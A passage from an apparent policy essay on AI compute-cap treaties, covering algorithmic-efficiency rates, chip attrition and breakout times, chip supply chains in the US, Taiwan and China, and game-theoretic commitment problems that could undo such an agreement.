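Other researchers pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the computation needed to reach it falls across released models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its overall forecast for the following year is about twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike his earlier figure, this estimate includes the training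 that models receive after pretraining.

Comparisons of this kind rest on few models and can be badly wrong. In an extreme example from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* also pointed out, and its author agreed, that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, so they may look more efficient than they are.

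The next table applies the central estimates to B's frozen fleet. With no algorithmic progress, B's breakout time after two years would be 20.7 months.

| Source | What the rate describes | Yearly fall in required operations | B's breakout time after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation along the trend in notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 4.7 months |
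| Scher and colleagues | Historical trend in pretraining | 3-fold | 2.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 6 days |
| MIRI | Forecast for matching existing models | 20-fold | Under 2 days |

The highest rates probably don't apply to a first breakout, because they describe catching up with a model that already exists. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable, and it can often train its own model on the stronger one's output. Under a working agreement, nobody has built the forbidden system, so the first violator has nothing to copy. The rates would be more relevant to a country racing to match a violator that had already succeeded, particularly if it could obtain or use the violator's model.

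A twofold or threefold annual reduction in required operations therefore seems a sensible planning figure for a first breakout, though tenfold is possible. The conclusion about frozen stocks holds at any of these rates. Even the 1.57-fold rate cuts required operations by 36 percent a year, which is faster than any fleet described so far lost chips, including Titan's with its defective resistors.

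### Would a cap on chips slow the research too?

All of these rates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If new methods help mainly in larger runs, a cap might slow progress in methods as well as growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues think it could slow progress in methods substantially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on computing power drives algorithmic progress. In their model, growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is proportional to growth in computing power. Taken literally, this implies that a complete freeze on computing power would eventually end growth in task length.

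There is good evidence against such a strong link. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models whose developers published their methods. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. The experiments have been getting bigger. If the trend continues, a typical one will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028, but B has 500 times as many. The study counts only the experiments that researchers published when they introduced each idea, and leaves out failed attempts and later tests in large models. Even if the true requirement were a hundred times higher, B's frozen fleet could meet it.

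Ho also notes that AI capabilities improved during the year before he wrote, when training computation grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that need larger training runs do. On balance, a freeze would probably slow algorithmic progress but not stop it, and progress would have to slow severely before attrition outweighed it. At 3 percent annual attrition, methods need to improve by only a little over 3 percent a year to offset the loss of chips.

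### What a research ban would change

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. A fully effective ban would hold required operations at 10²⁸, so aging would again lengthen breakout times. After five years, B would need 22.7 months to break out, and the differences between replacement rules would matter as much as in the first table.

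A partial ban would also help, though less. If methods kept improving by 20 percent a year, B would need 9.1 months after five years, which is less than half its time at signature but far longer than three days.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Without such limits, monitoring rules would have to keep tightening as methods improved. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require inspection of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. If methods improved threefold a year, that limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year and to less than one after three to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous,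 and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

Research would be much harder for governments to inspect than data centers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they propose interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Barnett sees an advantage in the small number of experts, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers may also keep them out of secret research programs. A ban aimed at human researchers would also achieve much less once AI could do the research itself.

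A single secret advance in algorithms could undo the effect of years of compliance, and an inspector who counted B's chips would not detect it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced required operations 7.2-fold. An advance of that size would cut B's breakout time after five years from 22.7 months to 3.2.

Breakout time also depends on what the ban covers. Patel and Han found that better training text gave more than three times the gain that better recipes did, at least in small models. If a ban stopped work on recipes but let data improve at the rate they measured, about 1.5-fold a year, B would need only 2.9 months after five years. It would be hard to extend the ban to data without affecting ordinary software businesses, because much of the improvement came from collecting and filtering web pages, which companies also do for harmless reasons.

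Some proposals would let researchers develop new methods but stop anyone from using the dangerous ones. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses one in which the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing. Companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which ones they could use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once, so the number of operations it needed would drop on the first day. By 2033, it would also have about 100 times as much computing power as when the pause began.

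Forethought leans toward the opposite approach, which is to stop adding hardware and let software advance slowly. Governments can add hardware later if they decide it is safer, but an unneeded data center is hard to get rid of. In the formula, though, cutting the required operations tenfold shortens breakout time as much as a tenfold increase in chips. Breakout times would therefore keep falling under a hardware freeze unless the controls on software also worked.

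### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that doubling the number of chips always halves the time a run takes. But training proceeds in steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. More chips let a developer process more data in each step, but beyond some point the extra data hardly improves the result, so adding chips hardly shortens the run. This limits large fleets most. If no run could finish in less than two months, A's upgraded fleet would need two months instead of 1.6, and B's relative breakout time would be about 11 instead of 14. The shortest times above, such as three days, are doubtful for the same reason.

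The formula counts only the final run, so experiments would add to both countries' times. If the experiments used as much computation as the final run, A would need 9.8 months at signature and B 39. B would still take four times as long, but the gap between their finishing dates would double. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, so a country with a small fleet might take even longer to find the methods it needed.

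Some of this work also depends more on people than on chips. Researchers have to decide what to test, understand the results and combine their findings. AI could do more of this, but even millions of AI researchers might struggle to coordinate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, which argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining such work may limit the pace of progress. Like preparation, this would add time for both countries and bring the ratio closer to one.

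Data could shorten or lengthen a breakout. Text and records don't wear out as chips do, and a cap on hardware would not stop a country from collecting more of them. A country that spent five years gathering good training data would need fewer operations during the breakout. One that lacked data for a particular skill might have to spend months producing it, however many chips it had. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it.

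The largest omission is that a country can use its chips to run existing AI models instead of training a new one. Running models also takes less computation each year as algorithms improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this reduction is about threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools several estimates and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. At 2.5-fold a year, B's frozen fleet could do roughly 85 times as much AI work after five years as at the start, despite losing 14 percent of its computing power.

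If that work included AI research, algorithmic progress could speed up further progress. Tadepalli asks when it would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, two things have to improve quickly enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it gets from each chip. If the share of tasks grows too slowly, people become the bottleneck because they still have to do the rest. If the work per chip grows too slowly, the same chips are spread across more tasks, and each task gets less computing power.

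He estimates that the share of tasks is probably growing fast enough for progress to accelerate, while efficiency is very close to the threshold. Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress accelerates only if that figure is above two. The acceleration occurred in 49 percent of his simulations, though he cautions against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out researchers' need for computing power to do training runs and experiments, which could prevent or slow the acceleration.

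The formula could therefore greatly overestimate how long a country needs if it already has a model that can do AI research. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A country could lose most of its chips to age and still have enough to run such a model.

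## Which countries can replace their aging chips

In the examples so far, Country A could replace its chips because it had factories, while Country B had no supplier. Real countries are harder to classify. The United States designs the best AI chips but relies on Taiwan and South Korea to make them. China makes slower ones largely by itself, and nearly every other country buys its chips.

A producing party to an agreement is one that can make replacement accelerators in fabrication plants it controls. A non-producing party has to import them or do without.

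### What a replacement needs

Making an accelerator takes a design, a factory to print the circuits, special machines for that factory, fast memory and a way to join the parts. A country that lacks any one of these can't make a replacement.

The American companies NVIDIA, Google and AMD design most of the world's leading accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer, ahead of smaller firms such as Cambricon.

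TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes NVIDIA's processors on silicon wafers. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a number of nanometers, such as 7nm or 4nm. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. TSMC made NVIDIA's A100 with a 7nm process and the H100 with a 4nm one.

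The newest chipmaking processes depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. So Chinese factories have to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Micron is American, but it makes most of its memory in Asia.

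The last step is advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a base of very fine wiring. TSMC leads in this step too. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. He believed no other company could do this yet, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the call.

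A country that only wants to keep its computing power constant doesn't need the newest technology. A 7nm factory can make chips that are at least as fast as an A100, so its output can make up for losses in an older fleet. The country just has to make more of these chips and find the electricity to run them.

### American designs and Taiwanese factories

TSMC now makes some of NVIDIA's chips in the United States. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the company's first Arizona factory, a 4nm plant, is increasing production and contributing to profits. In July the factory produced some of the first American-made processors for NVIDIA's GB300, part of the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's. But Saleem (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that these processors still had to be flown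 to Taiwan for packaging before they could be used in a data center.

TSMC has finished building its second Arizona factory and is installing the machines. Volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027, and machines for a third factory should start arriving that September. The company has raised its total US commitment to $265 billion. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) says the money will pay for at least four more factories using a 2nm process, and for packaging plants.

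Most of the growth in production will still happen in Taiwan. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced factories and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six in all other countries combined. The US share of production should therefore rise, but American companies will probably still get most of their accelerators from Taiwan at the end of the decade.

Having a chip factory on its soil also gives a country only partial control over it. Wei has discussed working with Terafab, a chip factory project linked to Elon Musk, but said that TSMC would have to run any plant they shared. In an emergency, the US government could presumably order a domestic factory to keep working, but the factory would still need TSMC's engineers, and its processors would still need Korean memory. Intel has advanced factories and packaging lines in the United States, but NVIDIA designs its accelerators for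 TSMC's processes and would have to rework them before Intel could make them.

The United States can replace its best chips only as long as Taiwan and South Korea cooperate, so strictly speaking it is not yet a producing party.

### How much China can make

The most detailed comparison of Chinese and American chip output is *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. McGuire multiplied the number of chips that Huawei and NVIDIA were likely to make by the rated speeds of their chips. His middle case for Huawei followed the highest public estimates, and his aggressive case doubled them.

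| Year | Huawei chips, middle case | Huawei chips, aggressive case | NVIDIA chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of NVIDIA's, aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | About 2% |

Huawei's share falls in the aggressive case, even though it makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, because NVIDIA's chips are improving much faster. In late 2025 the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the two companies' published plans implied that the gap would grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, had a lower rating than the Ascend 910C it was already selling.

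McGuire's aggressive figures are generous to China, even though he wanted Washington to keep its export controls and low Chinese output supported his case. The US Commerce Department expected only 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. A 910C contains two dies, so Huawei would have had enough silicon for 750,000 of them and, with enough memory, could have come close to McGuire's aggressive figure.

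Counting Cambricon and Google as well would lower the Chinese share for 2025 from 5 percent to a little over 4. McGuire estimated that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would add about 12 percent to Huawei's computing power in the aggressive case, while Google's TPUs would add 34 percent to NVIDIA's.

McGuire expected Huawei to release the Ascend 960, its first chip more powerful than NVIDIA's H200, at the end of 2027. *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the training version up to the first quarter of 2027 and said that each 960 would be about twice as powerful as its predecessor, the 950. McGuire had assumed that Huawei would make only 950s in 2027. If all four million chips in his aggressive case were 960s instead, Huawei's share would be about 4 percent rather than 2 percent.

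It may not be able to make that many. At the same event, Huawei admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its chairman Eric Xu also said that Ascend chips now outsold NVIDIA's in China (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*). That is plausible, but NVIDIA's sales in China are so restricted that Huawei could pass them without an enormous output.

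Chinese chipmakers' latest results are strong, but it is hard to estimate from them how many accelerators the companies are producing. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that 90.8 percent of it came from China. SMIC attributed the better-than-expected quarter to demand for AI-related products such as specialty memory and controller chips, but gave no figure for accelerators. TSMC's revenue in the same quarter was $46.7 billion, nearly fifteen times SMIC's.

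Memory is the more promising sign for China. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, took in $17.8 billion in the third quarter, about seven times as much as a year earlier. CXMT makes DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to produce HBM. Part of the increase came from higher prices during a worldwide shortage, and the revenue figure doesn't measure how much HBM the company can make. But its rapid growth gives it the money to expand, and a lack of HBM held Huawei back in 2025. If Huawei's HBM shortage eases, McGuire's middle case will probably look too low.

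None of this brings China near American output. McGuire's estimated shares could be too low by a factor of two, but a tenfold error looks very unlikely before 2028.

### Enough to replace failures

For a cap on chip stocks, China's output relative to its own losses matters more than its output relative to NVIDIA's. The Commerce Department's 200,000 chips for 2025 is the lowest estimate. Researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, found that a 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, so those chips were worth roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by the share of chips that fail each year gives the largest fleet this output could sustain:

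120,000 ÷ 0.05 = 2.4 million H100-equivalents at 5 percent attrition,

120,000 ÷ 0.01 = 12 million H100-equivalents at 1 percent.

Even at the higher failure rate, China could maintain a larger fleet than Country A. It would fall behind only if a rival could replace its worn-out chips with much faster ones.

One serious doubt about this calculation is that much of Huawei's output may have come from a stockpile of Taiwanese dies that it cannot refill. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. If none had gone into other products, they would have been enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, well above the 900,000 in his middle case for 2025 and 2026 combined. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of these chips. The newer Ascends will be a better guide to what China can make alone, since Huawei designed them for production at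 home.

### US export licenses and Beijing's limits

China could also replace old chips by importing them, but Beijing and Washington both restrict the trade. Washington has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Chips that pass through the United States on their way to China face a 25 percent tariff. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

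NVIDIA has stopped these sales. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

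Beijing had already kept most of the H200s out of mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese processors for running finished models. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US licenses allow each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of these must stay outside the mainland.

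McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal to import a weaker NVIDIA chip, the H20, was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. That now looks less likely, because Beijing has been nearly as strict with the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. Both decisions make sense if Beijing wants to guarantee customers for Chinese chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, which is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

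The policy is costly for Chinese companies. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times as much as a year earlier. Large companies are buying weaker hardware in bulk instead. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

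A government that expected to sign a cap on chip stocks might reasonably do the opposite and import as many chips as it could before the count. Beijing has so far given more weight to building an industry that could replace chips later. The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the chips in Hong Kong are already on Chinese territory. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the 600,000 chips amount to 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than Country B's whole fleet in the last example. In a breakout, trucks could take them to mainland data centers within days, though installing them would take longer. Negotiators would have to decide whose total these chips count toward.

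The new US rule on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

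### Countries that only buy

Most governments have no prospect of making their own accelerators, so they depend on what the United States allows them to buy. The November rule also required licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials feared that buyers there would pass the chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a license if the exporter reports the transaction. A data center in Malaysia may therefore be able to replace its chips easily or not at all, depending on who owns it.

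Some countries supply something essential to AI chips but cannot make the chips on their own. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes materials and equipment that chip factories everywhere use. Any of them could halt production elsewhere, which would give them considerable influence over an agreement even if they held few accelerators.

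Taiwan comes closest to being able to replace its aging chips alone, because it has both the factories and the packaging plants. It would still need American designs and Korean memory to make NVIDIA's chips. It might also be excluded from the negotiations, because China claims the island and most governments do not recognize it as a state. If it were excluded, an agreement between the United States and China would depend on factories that belong to neither country.

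### Losing a supplier

A party can lose the ability to replace its chips much faster than it loses the chips themselves. Huawei stopped producing its first Ascend 910 in 2020, when the Trump administration barred it from using TSMC. Huawei still had a working design but no factory to make it. Replacing TSMC with a domestic manufacturer took years, and Huawei apparently still needed TSMC's silicon in 2023 and 2024.

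The H200 trade changed even more quickly. In less than a year it went from prohibited to licensed to halted, and no agreement on AI was involved. A country that had planned to replace its chips with H200s would have had to revise its breakout estimates each time.

The greatest risk for the United States is losing Taiwan's chip production to war, a blockade or an earthquake. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first factory was still increasing production in mid-2026. Building a full substitute from scratch could take as long, even in an emergency. Without Taiwan, the Arizona factories would also have nowhere suitable to send most of their processors for packaging until packaging plants open in the United States.

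Under one-for-one replacement, Country A's two million H100-equivalents would grow to six million in five years. If it lost its supplier on the first day, it would instead have about 1.9 million after five years at 1 percent annual attrition, or 1.55 million at 5 percent. Most of its existing chips would survive, but it would not get the faster replacements it had been counting on. Its breakout time would be more than three times as long as it had planned, before allowing for better algorithms.

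A blockade of Taiwan would also reduce American chip production far more than Chinese production, because China's accelerator industry has had to manage without TSMC, apart from the dies it obtained illicitly. China would gain relative to the United States without making or hiding any extra chips. The Arizona plants reduce this risk, and packaging chips and making memory in the United States would reduce it much further.

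### What happens if chip design stands still

The American lead depends on continued improvement. An agreement might also halt that improvement by banning accelerators faster than the best ones on sale when it took effect. NVIDIA could not release anything faster, but Huawei could keep improving its chips until they were just as fast as NVIDIA's.

How long this took would depend on the size of the gap and the speed of Huawei's progress. If its chips were a fifth as powerful as the best American ones and improved by 40 percent a year, they would catch up in just under five years. At 20 percent a year, they would need nearly nine. If the American chips were seventeen times as powerful, catching up would take a little over eight years at the faster rate and more than fifteen at the slower one. The date of the freeze would matter a great deal, because the gap was widening when McGuire measured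 it.

A country's whole fleet of chips catches up more slowly than its newest chips do. In a simple example, two countries have the same number of chips, the leader's chips are five times as fast, and each country replaces a fifth of its fleet every year. If the leader's chips keep improving by 50 percent a year and the follower's by 40 percent, the leader's advantage in total computing power grows from 5 times to about 6.5 times in five years. If the leader's chips stop improving at the start while the follower's continue to improve, the advantage falls to about 1.7 times after five years and disappears after nine.

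Catching up is often easier than leading, partly because the follower's engineers can take apart chips already on the market. But China's main obstacle is manufacturing. The 910C is already among the most powerful chips made at 7nm, and McGuire judged in December 2025 that SMIC could not yet go beyond that process. China would probably need its own EUV machines to match the best American chips one for one. Huawei's new plans suggest that it can still improve considerably by other means, such as joining more silicon in each package and linking more chips together, though both use more electricity for the same work.

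The ban's wording would also matter. A limit on chip speed would let the lagging party catch up to that limit, while a ban on any new chip or manufacturing process would leave each party where it started. China would have little reason to accept the second version, which would make China's disadvantage permanent. That version would also be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to monitor work inside factories and design offices as well as the finished chips.

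If the speeds became equal, the advantage could pass to China. McGuire believes that China already matches or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, data, research talent and algorithms, and that the American lead in AI rests on chips alone. He may be understating other American strengths, such as the country's large cloud companies, which were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. But if he is broadly right, a country with equally fast chips, more electricity and a complete supply chain at home could expand faster in a breakout than one that still waited for parts from Taiwan and South Korea. The new plants in Arizona could prevent this if they and their packaging lines were finished before China caught up. Current schedules give them a good chance of finishing in time, but memory would remain a weakness unless the United States also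 produced more of it.

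## Why a foreseeable shift in breakout times can undo an agreement

If Country A can replace its chips and Country B can't, both governments can see years ahead that B's position will get worse. B must then choose between keeping to the agreement as its position weakens and breaking out while it is still fairly strong. Political scientists have studied the same choice in the origins of wars and call it a commitment problem.

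### Why A's promises are hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. The first is that each government knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to exaggerate. The second is that a settlement that suits both sides today may still give one of them a reason to break it later, and there is no higher authority to enforce it.

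A predictable change in power creates the second problem. Suppose A expects to grow stronger. A would like to promise B not to use its new strength to demand more. But both governments know that once A is stronger, B will have no better option than to accept new demands. B may therefore do better by fighting before A grows stronger. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by A. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions.

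Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where a stronger Russia could threaten Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear mostly made them more willing to risk a war. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the First World War.

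Under a cap on chips, A might later demand changes to the agreement itself, such as looser limits on its own data centers or more inspections of B's, and threaten to leave if B refused. B could also threaten to leave in the first year, but by the fifth that threat would be much weaker if A had upgraded its fleet. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI more broadly and concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of war before any state has built superintelligence.

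### How large and how fast the shift has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Two parties share a continuing stream of benefits. Each can use force to secure part of the stream, but doing so destroys some of it. The party that expects to grow stronger, here A, can try to buy B off. The most it can credibly offer is everything available now, plus whatever it will be unable to take by force later. If B can secure more than that by fighting now, B fights. In symbols, this happens when

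δ × M₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what A and B could each secure by using force at time t, and M₁(t+1) is what A could secure one period later. V is the total value of all present and future benefits. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next period relative to this one. The left side is A's gain in strength over one period, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. Bargaining fails when the gain is larger than the saving.

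The condition is simpler if fighting destroys a share d of all the benefits, A's chance of winning rises once by an amount Δ, and both governments are very patient. It then becomes

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, B fights only if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If fighting would destroy a tenth, the threshold falls to 11 points.

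Fearon's earlier model treats the damage from war as a one-time loss instead of a share lost permanently. A very patient government gives a one-time loss little weight compared with everything that follows, so even a small permanent shift could lead it to go to war. Whether a shift undoes an agreement therefore depends heavily on how long the losses from a breakout would last. Sanctions might end after a few years, while a war could do permanent damage.

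To apply this to chips, suppose for illustration that each country's chance of building the forbidden system first equals its share of their combined computing power. In the earlier five-year example, where A starts with four times B's computing power, B's chance is 20 percent at signature. After A has spent five years replacing chips one for one, B's chance is a little under 7 percent.

If that loss of 13 points came in one step, B would break out if its losses from doing so were less than about 12 percent of what was at stake. If the loss were spread over five years, it would average 2.7 points a year, and B would break out only if its losses from doing so were less than about 3 percent. The slower shift is less dangerous because the parties can adjust the terms every year, and A can make up for each small loss as it happens.

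Attrition alone gives B much less reason to hurry. If A only restores its original computing power, B's chance falls from 20 percent to about 18 percent over the five years, so a breakout would be worthwhile only if it did B almost no harm. If neither country can add chips and both fleets fail at the same rate, B's chance doesn't change. A government might therefore gain a lot by acting early if it expected its rival to triple its computing power, but it would gain little if its only worry was losing a few percent of its own chips each year.

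An early breakout also has to succeed. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects more generally that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting removes the commitment problem. A failed breakout by B would not remove it, since A would still be stronger and would now have a grievance.

In the five-year example, B wins by breaking out at the start only if A fails to notice and respond for 14.6 months. After five years of upgrades by A, B would need about 21 months. Waiting lowers B's chances, but they were poor even at the start. The temptation to break out early should be strongest for a country that is nearly level today and expects to fall behind, such as one with many imported chips and no chip factories.

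### Whether the other side can see it coming

*Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military programs that governments choose to start. If a rival can detect such a program early, and the shift would be large enough to justify a war, the threat of attack can deter the program and keep the peace. If the program is easy to hide, a government may try to finish it before anyone reacts. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes mistakenly, as in the US invasion of Iraq in 2003.

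Each side chooses whether and how to replace its chips, though not when they fail. If the rules forbid replacing chips with faster ones, accurate counts of new chips would let B object before A had a much faster fleet, when an objection would have the most effect. But B has no violation to object to if the rules allow the upgrade, and it would see from each year's count that it is falling behind.

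Hidden replacement would be worse for both A and B. Even if A had declared every new chip, B might suspect it of hiding some and break out to avoid being surprised. Good inspection removes this reason for an early breakout, but not the reason created by a lawful and fully visible upgrade.

### How much the first defector gains

Even between equal countries, an agreement can fail if whoever leaves first gets a large head start. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, give a simple test for this problem as part of a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices attached to AI chips that could prove what a chip had been used for or block forbidden uses. The test would also apply to other forms of verification.

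They set the value of the agreement to each side at 1. Winning a race outside it is worth U, while losing the race, or a catastrophe that harms everyone, is worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, leaving doesn't pay as long as

U × (1 − c) × w < 1.

In their example winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The agreement is then stable unless the first defector's chance of winning is above 74 percent. They think inspectors could detect a violation fast enough to prevent such high odds. The result is sensitive to how much governments want to win, and if winning were worth 2, the limit would fall to 56 percent. On the other hand, if winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is above one third, even a certain winner would stay. (The paper gives that threshold as 1/U, or two thirds,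 which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes agreements look somewhat safer than they are. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to another country than see everyone destroyed. That preference makes racing less frightening and leaving an agreement more attractive.

Powell shows that an advantage from moving first is also a commitment problem, because a state that holds back shifts power to its rival by letting it strike first. Bargaining fails if the difference between a side's chance of winning when it moves first and when it moves second, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d, where d is the fraction of the total value that fighting destroys. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a race reduces the two sides' combined value from 2 to an average of 1.35, so d is 32.5 percent. Powell's condition then gives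 the same limit of 74 percent on the chance of winning by moving first.

Aarne and Petrie hold the first defector's chance of winning constant, but aging chips would change it. Suppose, for illustration, that when the agreement is signed, A has a 70 percent chance of winning if it leaves first, and B has a 40 percent chance if it leaves first. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, leaving has an expected value of 0.95 for A and 0.54 for B, so both do better by staying.

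Now suppose both countries foresee that five years of upgrades will raise A's chance to 85 percent. A will then expect 1.15 from leaving, so it will leave, and B will expect about 0.20. If B discounts the future by 5 percent a year, five years of agreement followed by A's breakout are worth 0.38 to it today, less than the 0.54 it can expect from leaving now. B therefore breaks out at once, although neither country would want to leave if the balance stayed the same.

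If the upgrades raised A's chance to only 73 percent, A would not leave in the fifth year, so B would have no reason to leave in the first. A fairly small difference in what A is allowed to install could determine whether the agreement lasts past its first year.

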